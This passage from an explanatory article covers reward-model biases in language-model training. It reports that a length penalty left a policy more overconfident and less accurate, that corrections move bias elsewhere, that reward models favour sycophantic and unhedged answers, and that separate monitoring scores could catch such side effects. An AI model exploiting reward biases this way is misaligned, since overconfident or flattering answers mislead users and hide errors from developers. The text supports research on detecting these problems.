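Within each prompt, the correlation between rubric score and incorrect claims over training was +0.18. Pooling the data across prompts would have hidden the extra errors even from a developer who counted them, because hard questions led to both low rubric scores and many errors.

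### Biases that outlast a correction

The obvious response to a bias is to subtract it, as Lamparth and colleagues did with their length penalty. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, which at the strongest setting of 8 points per 100 tokens reduces the penalty by 2.7 points. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

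Their evidence here is stronger than a judge's opinion because trivia questions have known answers. The reward's only other part, a single Skywork score, couldn't have shown which quality was getting worse. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, since caveats add words, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident.

This side effect would have been hard to predict from correlations. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be at fault, and the answers endorsing the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty would make a policy more sycophantic.

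Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, adjusts each score for the length of the response. Across all responses to a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. On school maths problems, all five preferred longer answers, and one selected answers that were 3.6 points less accurate than before. ArmoRM's verbosity correction also relies on pooled data, so it could fail in the same way.

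The other correction, an internal edit proposed by Fein and colleagues, improved the selected answers with four of the five reward models and made them worse with the fifth. In their own tests, they found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in strong reward models despite earlier efforts to remove them. They also found two less familiar biases, towards the style of particular language models and towards answers in certain positions in a list. The position bias appeared in free-form text as well as in multiple-choice questions, and Fein and colleagues argue that training could pass it on to a policy. These reward models give only one number, so there are no separate scores to inspect. But even separate scores for attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and safety wouldn't include one for the style bias or the position bias.

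Separate scores would be more useful for catching such side effects if they also covered qualities that the reward ignores. A confidence score with a weight of zero would not have affected Lamparth and colleagues' training, and it could have shown the policy becoming more confident while there was still time to stop. Given what happened with GPT-4o-mini, this score should come from a different judge than the reward does. Such monitoring is rare. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases or the policies trained on them, and found that 12 reported better policies without the measurements needed to tell whether the correction had shifted the problem to other biases.
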